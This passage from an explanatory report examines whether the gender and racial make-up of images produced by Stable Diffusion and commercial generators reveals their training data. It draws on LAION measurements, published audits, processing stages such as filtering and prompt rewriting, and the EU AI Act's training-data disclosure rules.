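| Closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Closest, no gender indicator | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

*Amplification in percentage points, Stable Diffusion 1.4.*

The two changes together removed about two-thirds of the average amplification. Amplification fell similarly for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 12.07 to 3.59 points. The remaining amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts but not for the other two.

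The researchers then removed the mismatch by using the original training captions as prompts, with ten images for each caption. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of this test was easy, because a prompt that mentions a woman nearly always produces one. The generated gender matched the training image for 98.4% of captions with a gender indicator. For captions without one, average amplification was 2.05 points. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in such an average, but the researchers' plots show most occupations close to their training shares. This is the best evidence that Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced the proportions in its data when the prompts matched the training captions.

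The detailed results for engineers, in the paper's appendix, are less favourable to the model than the opening example. Women make up 20.6% of the training images of engineers, but between 0% and 2.6% of the outputs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and between 0% and 10.6% from version 1.5, depending on the prompt. If 10% of the training images with unmarked captions showed women, as in the opening example, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt produced far fewer. Captions therefore explain only part of the gap.

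Some of the rest may come from guidance or from the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, whose training data are not public, so the model's outputs may reflect that dataset as well as LAION. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) compared prompts that differed only in words such as "person", "man" and "woman". In version 1.4, the encoder's vectors for neutral prompts had an average similarity of 0.931 to the masculine versions and 0.909 to the feminine ones. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, which use another encoder, the two similarities differed by only 0.002, yet the images from neutral prompts still looked more like those from masculine prompts. The experiment did not test how much the encoder changes the share of women in the images.

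### Occupations left out of the averages

Seshadri and colleagues excluded any occupation in which women were the majority in the training images but the minority in the outputs, or the reverse. Their definition of amplification does not cover such cases. However, the excluded occupations include some of the largest differences between the training data and the outputs.

For the "face" prompt and Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rule excludes 14 of the 62 occupations. Women appear in 30.2% of the training images of surgeons but 82.5% of the outputs. For supervisors, the share falls from 65.2% to 18.3%. The average difference between training and output shares is 30 percentage points for the 14 excluded occupations and 12 for the other 48. The published average of 10.24 includes only those 48 occupations.

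Changing the captions also changes the training shares, and so changes which occupations cross the 50% line and are excluded. The rows in the table above may therefore average different occupations, which could explain some of the fall in amplification. Because of these exclusions, the average amplification can be low even if there are large errors in both directions, though this does not show that the caption effect is unimportant.

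### Selecting training images by appearance

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, selected training images from LAION by their CLIP similarity to texts such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter", rather than by their captions. They kept images that scored above 0.27, which gave 1.83 million images for more than 150 occupations. They generated 250 images per occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same texts as prompts, and labelled gender in both sets with a classifier trained on FairFace.

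Bias was amplified in 56% of occupations and reduced in 22%. In the remaining 22%, the output share was within four percentage points of the training share. Chance affects which category an occupation falls into. Even if a model exactly matched a training share of 50% women, about one in five samples of 250 images would differ from that share by more than four points. Chance does not explain why amplification was more than twice as common as reduction.

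The two ways of selecting images make different mistakes:

| Method | Images it misses | Images it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation in the caption | Engineers whose captions give only a name or a place | Images in which the word refers to something else |
| Similarity to a text | Engineers who do not look like engineers to CLIP | People who look like engineers but have another job |

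A biased similarity search could hide amplification. If CLIP associates engineering with men, the search will miss some female engineers and understate women's share of the training images, bringing it closer to their share in a male-dominated output. Friedrich and colleagues found such associations in CLIP and chose a low threshold to let more images through. They acknowledge that the selected images still partly reflect CLIP's bias. Ambiguous words also cause errors, as when a search for "dishwasher" mostly returned pictures of the appliance.

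Selecting images by appearance does not correct for gender indicators in captions either. An image captioned "female engineer" can still count towards the training share, even though the model learned to associate it with text that differs from the prompt. The 56% figure therefore does not measure the model's amplification alone. Seshadri and colleagues chose their nearest captions with a language model unrelated to CLIP, partly to avoid defining the training share with Stable Diffusion's own text encoder, but their method still depends on accurate captions.

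### What LAION contains

Later studies measured the people in LAION as a whole. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled 1,004,277 image addresses from the dataset's 2024 re-release, split almost equally between English and other languages. They could retrieve 464,161 images (46%) and found 79,902 faces large enough to label.

FairFace's classifier labelled 57% to 61% of the faces male, depending on the part of the dataset, while DeepFace labelled more than 70% male. Sampling error is at most about half a percentage point, so nearly all of this difference comes from the classifiers. If 60% of the faces were male and DeepFace labelled every man correctly, it would have to label at least a quarter of the women as men to reach 70%. Both classifiers found that white people made up 50% to 60% of the faces and that adults aged 20 to 39 were the most common age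 group. Among the smaller racial groups, FairFace found more Middle Eastern faces and fewer Asian ones than DeepFace did.

More than half of the addresses no longer led to a usable image, which adds further uncertainty because the people in the lost images may have differed from those in the remaining ones. The 2024 release also leaves out harmful material that was still included when Stable Diffusion's developers trained the early versions.

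In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled almost all of an earlier LAION collection. They had retrieved about 376 million image–text pairs in 2022, before many links disappeared. A program located people in the images, including those whose faces were not visible. After the researchers discarded people who appeared very small, about 200 million remained.

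Three vision-language models labelled a sample to build a gender classifier, and mostly examples on which all three agreed were kept. The classifier labelled about 42% of the people as men and 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or as mixed groups. Men therefore made up about 55% of those labelled as men or women. The classifier was 95% and 90% accurate on two other datasets with human labels.

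Race was harder to label. The classifier marked more than half of the people as unclear and about 28% as white, roughly four times as many as it marked as Black. In a check of 648 images, two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier (Cohen's kappa of 0.654 versus 0.638, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The male share in LAION is thus about 55%, 60% or 70%, depending on the collection, the classifier, and whether researchers count faces or whole people. The training share for a particular prompt can differ from all of these figures. In captions containing crime-related words, for example, Girrbach and colleagues found that the share of men was 57% higher, in relative terms, than in the dataset overall.

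### How well captions and images predict the outputs

Girrbach and colleagues used these labels to compare training images and outputs for more than 2,000 words that describe people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the training images that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the proportion showing women. They then generated images with the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word, stopping once they had 100 images that each showed one person of clear gender, or after 500 attempts.

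The share of women in the training images explained 64% of the variation in the share of women in the outputs of Stable Diffusion 1.1, and 63% for version 1.4. These R² values measure how closely the relationship between the two shares follows a straight line, not how closely the shares match. If the training shares for three words were 40%, 50% and 60% and the output shares were 20%, 50% and 80%, R² would be 100% even though the model had tripled the distance from 50%.

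The result is strong evidence that the data influence which words produce images of women and which produce images of men. It does not mean that the data cause 64% of the bias and the model causes the rest. Captions with gender indicators remained in the training counts, so the caption effect may account for some of the unexplained variation. The two models also learned from subsets of LAION-5B, while the training counts come from LAION-400M. The researchers expected the two collections to contain similar concepts but did not compare the models with their actual training images.

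An R² of 64% also leaves considerable uncertainty for individual words. The typical distance from the best-fitting line is √(1 − 0.64), or 60%, of the overall spread. The same calculation applies when an auditor estimates training shares from outputs. An auditor without the dataset does not know the line, but even one who did would reduce the typical error by only 40% compared with guessing the average training share for every word.

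### What the outputs would have revealed without the dataset

An auditor's simplest method is to assume that the training share equals the output share. The occupation figures published by Seshadri and colleagues can be used to test this. With the "face" prompt and Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method's average error across all 62 occupations is 16.4 percentage points, compared with 19.5 points for guessing 50% for every occupation. Averaging the outputs of all four prompts reduces the error only to 16.3 points.

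This is much worse than for the GANs of Zhou and colleagues, where counting gave an average error of 2.4 points for gender in CelebA. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because with hundreds of images per occupation it averages about two points or less. The main problem is that one prompt does not represent all the captions that mention an occupation.

Extreme outputs were more informative than moderate ones:

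| Women in outputs, "face" prompt | Occupations | Women in training images |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 13 | 15% to 31% |
| 10% to 90% | 42 | 13% to 81% |
| Above 90% | 7 | 76% to 95% |

In the first and last rows, an auditor would have identified the majority gender correctly but overestimated its share. In the middle row, the outputs were not a reliable guide even to which gender was the majority. About 83% of the generated surgeons and therapists alike were female, although women appeared in 30% of the training images of surgeons and 75% of those of therapists.

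The rule for extreme outputs also fails with the "portrait" prompt, which gave only 4.8% women for supervisors, although most supervisors in the training images were women. The other three prompts also gave less than 20% women, so comparing prompts would not have exposed the error. For attorneys, the results differed widely between prompts, with 9.4% women in portraits and 65.1% in images of attorneys at work. Teo and colleagues found similarly large differences between near-synonyms for "person".

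An auditor could make the narrower claim that the outputs reflect training images whose captions resemble the prompt and do not mention gender. The adjusted results support this claim reasonably well on average for the "face" prompt. To estimate the composition of all images of an occupation, the auditor would also need to know how often captions mention each gender. At the rates for mechanics, if the outputs showed 10% women and accurately matched the images whose captions do not mention gender, the full set would contain about 20% women. Other rates would give a different estimate, and an auditor cannot determine the rates from the outputs of neutral prompts.

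In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 100 images per occupation with each of four Stable Diffusion versions, from 1.5 to 3 Medium. In every version, 96% to 97% of the engineers looked male. They compared this with the US workforce, where women make up 16% of engineers, so the result does not show whether the training data had the same skew.

Studies of the same model report very different results for teachers. Gupta and Brown found that at least 76% of the teachers generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 looked male, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found that 58% to 87% were women, depending on the prompt. Women made up 63% of the teachers in the training images. Differences in prompts and labelling may each explain part of the disagreement. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to label every image, even if it detected no face, while Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP and discarded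 unclear cases. One of the researchers checked 50 of the DeepFace labels and agreed with 48, but this sample is too small to rule out frequent errors for a particular occupation. Without the training images, an auditor could have concluded from one study that the data showed mostly male teachers and from the other that it showed mostly female teachers.

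## What audits of commercial generators can say about undisclosed training data

Researchers studying early versions of Stable Diffusion could check their results against LAION. Most commercial image generators have no public training dataset, so auditors compare the outputs with an outside standard instead. Two audits from 2026 show how much the results depend on that standard.

### Two audits of commercial generators

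*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. The prompts never mentioned race but named a place, an occupation or a surname, as in "a person from Baltimore", because these correlate with race in the United States, where courts already accept them as indirect evidence of discrimination. Each model generated 15,000 images, 100 for each of 50 places, 50 occupations and 50 surnames. Every prompt requested a plain portrait in the style of an ID photo. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each person's apparent race.

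Each prompt names a place, occupation or surname, and the reference is the racial make-up of that group in US census data. The researchers measured the total variation distance between the outputs and the census, the proportion of images that would have to change racial category for the two to match.

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
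| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

*Average distance from census figures, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.*

Chance explains little of this. With 100 images per prompt, a generator that matched the census exactly would score no more than about 0.08.

Compared with the census, Imagen produced too many white people. It never reached the census share of Black people on prompts where that share was above 5%. Gemini labelled the people in only 172 of Imagen's images, about 1%, as Black. Stable Diffusion produced too few white people and too many Asian people, for example among CEOs and actors. All three models came close to the census for surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim.

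Two of the researchers also labelled 300 of the images. They agreed with each other somewhat more than with Gemini (Cohen's kappa of 0.786 versus 0.715). Gemini tended to label some faces as Hispanic that the researchers considered white, so Imagen's excess of white faces may be larger than the audit reports.

The models' ranking depends on the reference share. Mucher and colleagues do not claim that the census is the right target, and they point out that Stable Diffusion's outputs look more like the world's population, in which Asian people are much more common than in the United States. They also chose places, occupations and surnames with high shares of particular racial groups, so a generator that produced the same racial mix for every prompt would score badly even if that mix matched the country as a whole.

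In January 2026, Balestrio tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 with default settings, generating 400 images per model for each of four neutral prompts. Balestrio used no population figures, comparing the gender results with an even split and setting no target for race.

| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
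| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

DeepFace labelled 96% of the people in Gemini's images and 97% of those in GPT's as white. The average estimated age was 26.5 years for the people in Gemini's images and 31.7 for those in GPT's.

GPT's four results differ, so no single training share can equal all of them. Each prompt may correspond to a different part of the training data, as with the captions in LAION, and later processing may affect some prompts more than others.

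Balestrio suggests that Gemini's female majority may come from deliberate efforts to counteract male bias, and GPT's male majority from a closer match to uncurated web data. The audit cannot test either idea. Its racial results fit poorly with the explanation for Gemini, because a developer trying to increase diversity would probably have addressed race as well as gender.

Neither census figures nor equal shares describe what a company put into its dataset, so neither audit measures a training share.

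### Processing between the dataset and the picture

In a commercial product, many steps can change a group's share before a user sees the image. Developers first remove some of the data. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the image and video generator FLUX 3, lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. OpenAI reports the same three steps for GPT-5.2, although that model is not its image generator. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), for Firefly Image Model 5, describes using classifiers and human moderators to screen out harmful content.

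A filter changes a group's share if it removes that group's images more often than other groups' images. Suppose half of the people in a collection are women, and a safety filter removes 20% of the images of women but only 5% of the images of men. The share of women falls to 46%. Deduplication changes the weights of the remaining images. A stock photograph of a male engineer that appears 500 times may count only once afterwards. A group's share of the training data therefore depends on whether an auditor means the data a company collected or the data that remained after filtering.

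Some of the training images may also come from other generators. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 partly on images from its earlier FLUX models, and Adobe also used synthetic images. If one-fifth of a dataset comes from a generator that produces 90% men, and 60% of the people in the rest are men, then men make up 66% of the people in the full dataset. An auditor might attribute the whole imbalance to the company's choice of photographs, when part of it comes from an older model.

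Developers often fine-tune a model on a smaller dataset after the main training run. The FLUX 3 training data, for example, include curated fine-tuning collections and images that vendors made for specific uses. A fine-tuned model's output share therefore reflects more than one dataset, and the earlier one can still dominate, as it did in some of the language models fine-tuned on medical conversations. Smith and colleagues also describe fine-tuning methods that aim for chosen demographic proportions. A developer can use these to change the output share without collecting a more balanced dataset.

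Preference tuning rewards a model for images that people, or a model trained on their judgments, rate highly. According to Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), the company uses some of its data to support reinforcement learning, a common way to apply such rewards. Human ratings could favour one group. When Maluleke and colleagues asked annotators which of two real photographs looked more realistic, the annotators chose the photograph of the white person slightly more often. If raters of generated images have the same tendency, preference tuning would increase the share of white faces.

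A generator can include components that other companies trained on their own data. Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists 479 million licensed images for its FIBO generators. FIBO also uses a text encoder from Hugging Face and an image compressor from Alibaba, and Bria does not vouch for the origin of either one's training data. Smith and colleagues argue that a compressor may discard details that were rare in its training data, such as certain skin tones or facial structures, and that the decoder cannot then restore them. They infer this from how compression works and do not measure its effect on a group's share of the generated images.

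A service can also rewrite the user's prompt. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, had a language model replace prompts such as "a doctor" with versions that specify a race or skin tone, in proportions the user chooses. They tested the method on 36 prompts and four image models, including the commercial DALL-E 2. The skin tones in the images moved towards the chosen target without any change to the models' weights, though the experiment doesn't show which companies rewrite prompts.

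Finally, a filter may refuse a request or block a finished image. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Mack et al. (2024) in which a system answered the prompt "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" with a message about its content policy. A filter that blocks images of one group more often than images of others lowers that group's share of the images users receive.

### One output share, several possible training shares

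Suppose that 80% of the doctors in a service's pictures look like men, and that the auditor has removed labelling errors. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Men in the matching training images | What happens afterwards | Men in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copying | 80% | Nothing changes the share | 80% |
| Guidance | 65% | Guidance exaggerates the majority | 80% |
| Prompt rewriting | 90% | The service rewrites a quarter of prompts to give an even split | 80% |

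The last row follows from 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. In the guidance row, a strength of about 1.2 or 3.8 would raise 65% to 80%, depending on which of the two earlier guidance calculations is used. Generating more images would make the auditor more certain of the 80% but would not help the auditor tell which explanation is right.

Many other combinations also give 80%. If the model copies its data faithfully but the service rewrites some fraction r of the prompts to give an even split, then

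training share = (80% − r × 50%) / (1 − r)

This gives a share of men of 80% if the service rewrites no prompts and 100% if it rewrites 40% of them. Men may not be the majority in the training images. By the odds formula for guidance, a guidance strength of 2.5 can raise a 45% share of men to 80% if men make up 30% of the model's unlabelled pictures.

More access to the system would separate the three explanations. The next table shows the share of men that the auditor would find under each one:

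| Access | Faithful copying | Guidance | Prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished images only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unmodified prompts | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Guidance turned off | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Unmodified prompts and guidance turned off | 80% | 65% | 90% |
| Random sample of the matching training images | 80% | 65% | 90% |

A company could let auditors bypass the rewriter or show them the final prompt. Without that access, an auditor might still detect rewriting by comparing images returned for the same request. Suppose the service returns four images per request and a rewritten prompt specifies one gender for all four. Under faithful copying, all four doctors would be women in only 0.16% of requests (0.2⁴). With the rewriting in the table, the figure would be about 12.5%, because one request in eight would specify a woman. The test doesn't work if the service rewrites the prompt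 separately for each image.

With the model's weights, an auditor can run the generator without the service's rewriter and filters, and can usually control guidance as well. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has openly released weights. But released weights often come from a model that has already been fine-tuned or preference-tuned. With the base weights, saved before those stages, an auditor could measure how much the tuning changed the output share. The base model's output share would still be an estimate of the training share, because even without guidance a model may not reproduce its data exactly.

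A random sample of the training data avoids this problem. With 400 images of doctors, the margin of error is less than five percentage points, enough to tell 65%, 80% and 90% apart. The auditor would need to choose the sample, or at least verify that it was random, but the company would not have to release its whole dataset. The company and the auditor would also have to agree on which captions count as a match for the prompt.

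An auditor could also calibrate the system with models trained on known data. The company would train several versions on datasets with, say, 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% men and run each version through the same later stages. The auditor could then see which training share leads to an output share of 80%. This works only if the output share changes with the training share. If the service rewrote every prompt to give an even split, the outputs would be 50% men whatever the data contained.

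### A dataset and the distribution it came from

A finding of 90% could describe the particular images in a dataset or the source from which the company drew them. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks*, define property inference as learning about the source, which they call the training distribution. In their definition, a trainer picks one of two distributions at random, draws a dataset from it and trains a model. The distributions might contain 50% and 70% women, for example. An attacker then examines the model and guesses which distribution the trainer used. The attacker's success is

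advantage = | P(guesses A when A is true) − P(guesses A when B is true) |

The advantage is 0 for someone who guesses at random and 1 for someone who is always right.

A dataset can differ by chance from the distribution it was drawn from, which could noticeably affect the composition of a small fine-tuning set. If a group makes up 2% of the source, a random sample of 1,000 images will usually contain between 11 and 29 images of it. Chance hardly affects a web-scale dataset, because the group's share of a random sample of a billion images would be almost exactly 2%.

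An auditor needs to know about the distribution to find out whether a company's collection method tends to miss a group. Whether a model had enough examples of that group depends on the dataset, including any changes that filtering made after collection.

An inference method can look better than it is if the datasets used to test it differ in more than the property being inferred. Ganju et al. (2018) reported that their method could tell with 97% accuracy whether a classifier's census training data contained 38% or 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced this result in the original setting. When they repeated the test with no overlap between the trainer's and the attacker's data, and with equal dataset sizes and label proportions, accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The original method may have relied partly on other differences between the datasets.

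Calibration models for an image generator would likewise need separate data and datasets that differ only in the attribute of interest. Training them would also be expensive. Suri and Evans used 1,000 small models per distribution for their strongest attack and 50 for a simpler one. A few versions of a large image generator might be enough to draw a rough calibration curve, but too few to estimate well how much the output share varies between training runs.

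### Groups that never appear

DeepFace labelled none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's images as Black. If it recognised every Black face, Black people would make up less than about 0.2% of Gemini's output for these four prompts, at 95% confidence. However, about 33 of the same images had measured skin tones in the two darkest Fitzpatrick types, which raises some doubt about the labels. Lighting or make-up may have darkened the measured tones, or DeepFace may have mislabelled some of the faces.

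Even a true output share of zero would not show that the training data contained no Black people. Guidance can reduce a small group's share of the output to almost nothing, and preference tuning or an output filter could remove the group entirely. A small fine-tuning set might also leave out the group by chance. If a group makes up 0.1% of the source images, more than a third of random samples of 1,000 images would contain no one from it.

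An auditor can learn more by requesting the missing group explicitly. If the generator makes realistic and varied images, it has probably learned from examples of that group but rarely depicts the group when given neutral prompts. If the images are poor, the training data may have contained few examples, or the text encoder or compressor may have lost the relevant details. A refusal shows only that a filter blocked the request. Even if the images are good, the auditor cannot tell how common the group was in the training data, or be certain that it was there at all.

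Low variety among images of a group is another ambiguous sign of bias in the training data. Mucher and colleagues found that, in all three generators, images labelled Black resembled one another more than images of other racial groups did. Too few training examples could cause this, but so could guidance or fine-tuning that makes each group look more uniform.

### What disclosure rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. One stated aim is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and, where appropriate, protect people from discrimination. However, the template does not require developers to report the share of women,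 or of any other group, in the data.

The disclosure form mentions demographics in two places. In a field for other characteristics of the training data, developers describe "demographic specificities" only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. A separate section, on data a company collected with its own web crawlers, requires a description of the content, including its demographic characteristics. That section does not cover licensed data or public datasets that someone else compiled.

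The European Commission also says that developers do not have to disclose the exact mix of data sources. They report the number of images as one of three ranges, the largest being "more than 1 billion images". The summary has to cover every training stage, including fine-tuning and alignment, but an auditor can't use it to calculate how much each stage contributed.

The published summaries for image generators contain very little about demographics:

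| Developer and model | Crawled the web? | Entry under "other characteristics" |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe, Firefly Image Model 5 | No | "N/A" |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX 3 | No | The model's purpose and abilities, with no demographic information |
| Bria, FIBO | No | "Diverse representation" across ethnicities, ages and genders, with no figures |

All three developers state that they used no crawlers, so the stricter requirement on crawled data hardly affects them. An auditor can still get some leads from the summaries. Adobe, for example, names OpenImages v7, a public dataset whose images an auditor could label. Labeling them would show what the dataset contains, but not its share of the training data.

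A complete summary of training data can still leave each group's share of that data unknown. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) scored five summaries on 242 criteria. The summary for an earlier Bria model received a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness, partly because the template requires little detail about licensed data. These grades measure how well a developer completed the template, so they do not show whether an outsider could work out each group's share.

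Some summaries are also missing. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Around that date, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that even published summaries were very hard to find. The lab's list of missing summaries, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has included Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, one of the two generators that Balestrio tested. Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, have until August 2027 to publish theirs.

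### Why auditors still measure outputs

Users see an imbalance in a generator's images regardless of which stage produced it. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about how common different groups are. Mucher and colleagues cite a study by Sim et al. (2025) in which biased AI images increased viewers' implicit bias. A school choosing between two generators can compare their pictures of lawyers without knowing how either company trained its model.

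The company is also responsible for the whole product, including the filters and the prompt rewriter. If the outputs are unacceptable, it can look for the cause using information that outsiders lack, and public measurements can pressure it to do so. Balestrio notes that after the *Gender Shades* audit (2018) reported high error rates for darker-skinned women in commercial face-analysis systems, the companies updated their products and substantially reduced the gaps.

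Repeating an audit shows whether an output share has changed. The auditor needs to use the same prompts, settings and labelling method each time, and enough images to detect a change of the expected size. If the share of men among generated doctors fell from 80% to 70%, the measured change would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points with 100 images per round, so the auditor could easily miss it. With 400 images per round, it would be about six points.

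A change in the outputs does not mean the company changed its training data. In the example with 90% men in the training images, the service could cause the same fall from 80% to 70% by rewriting half the prompts instead of a quarter.
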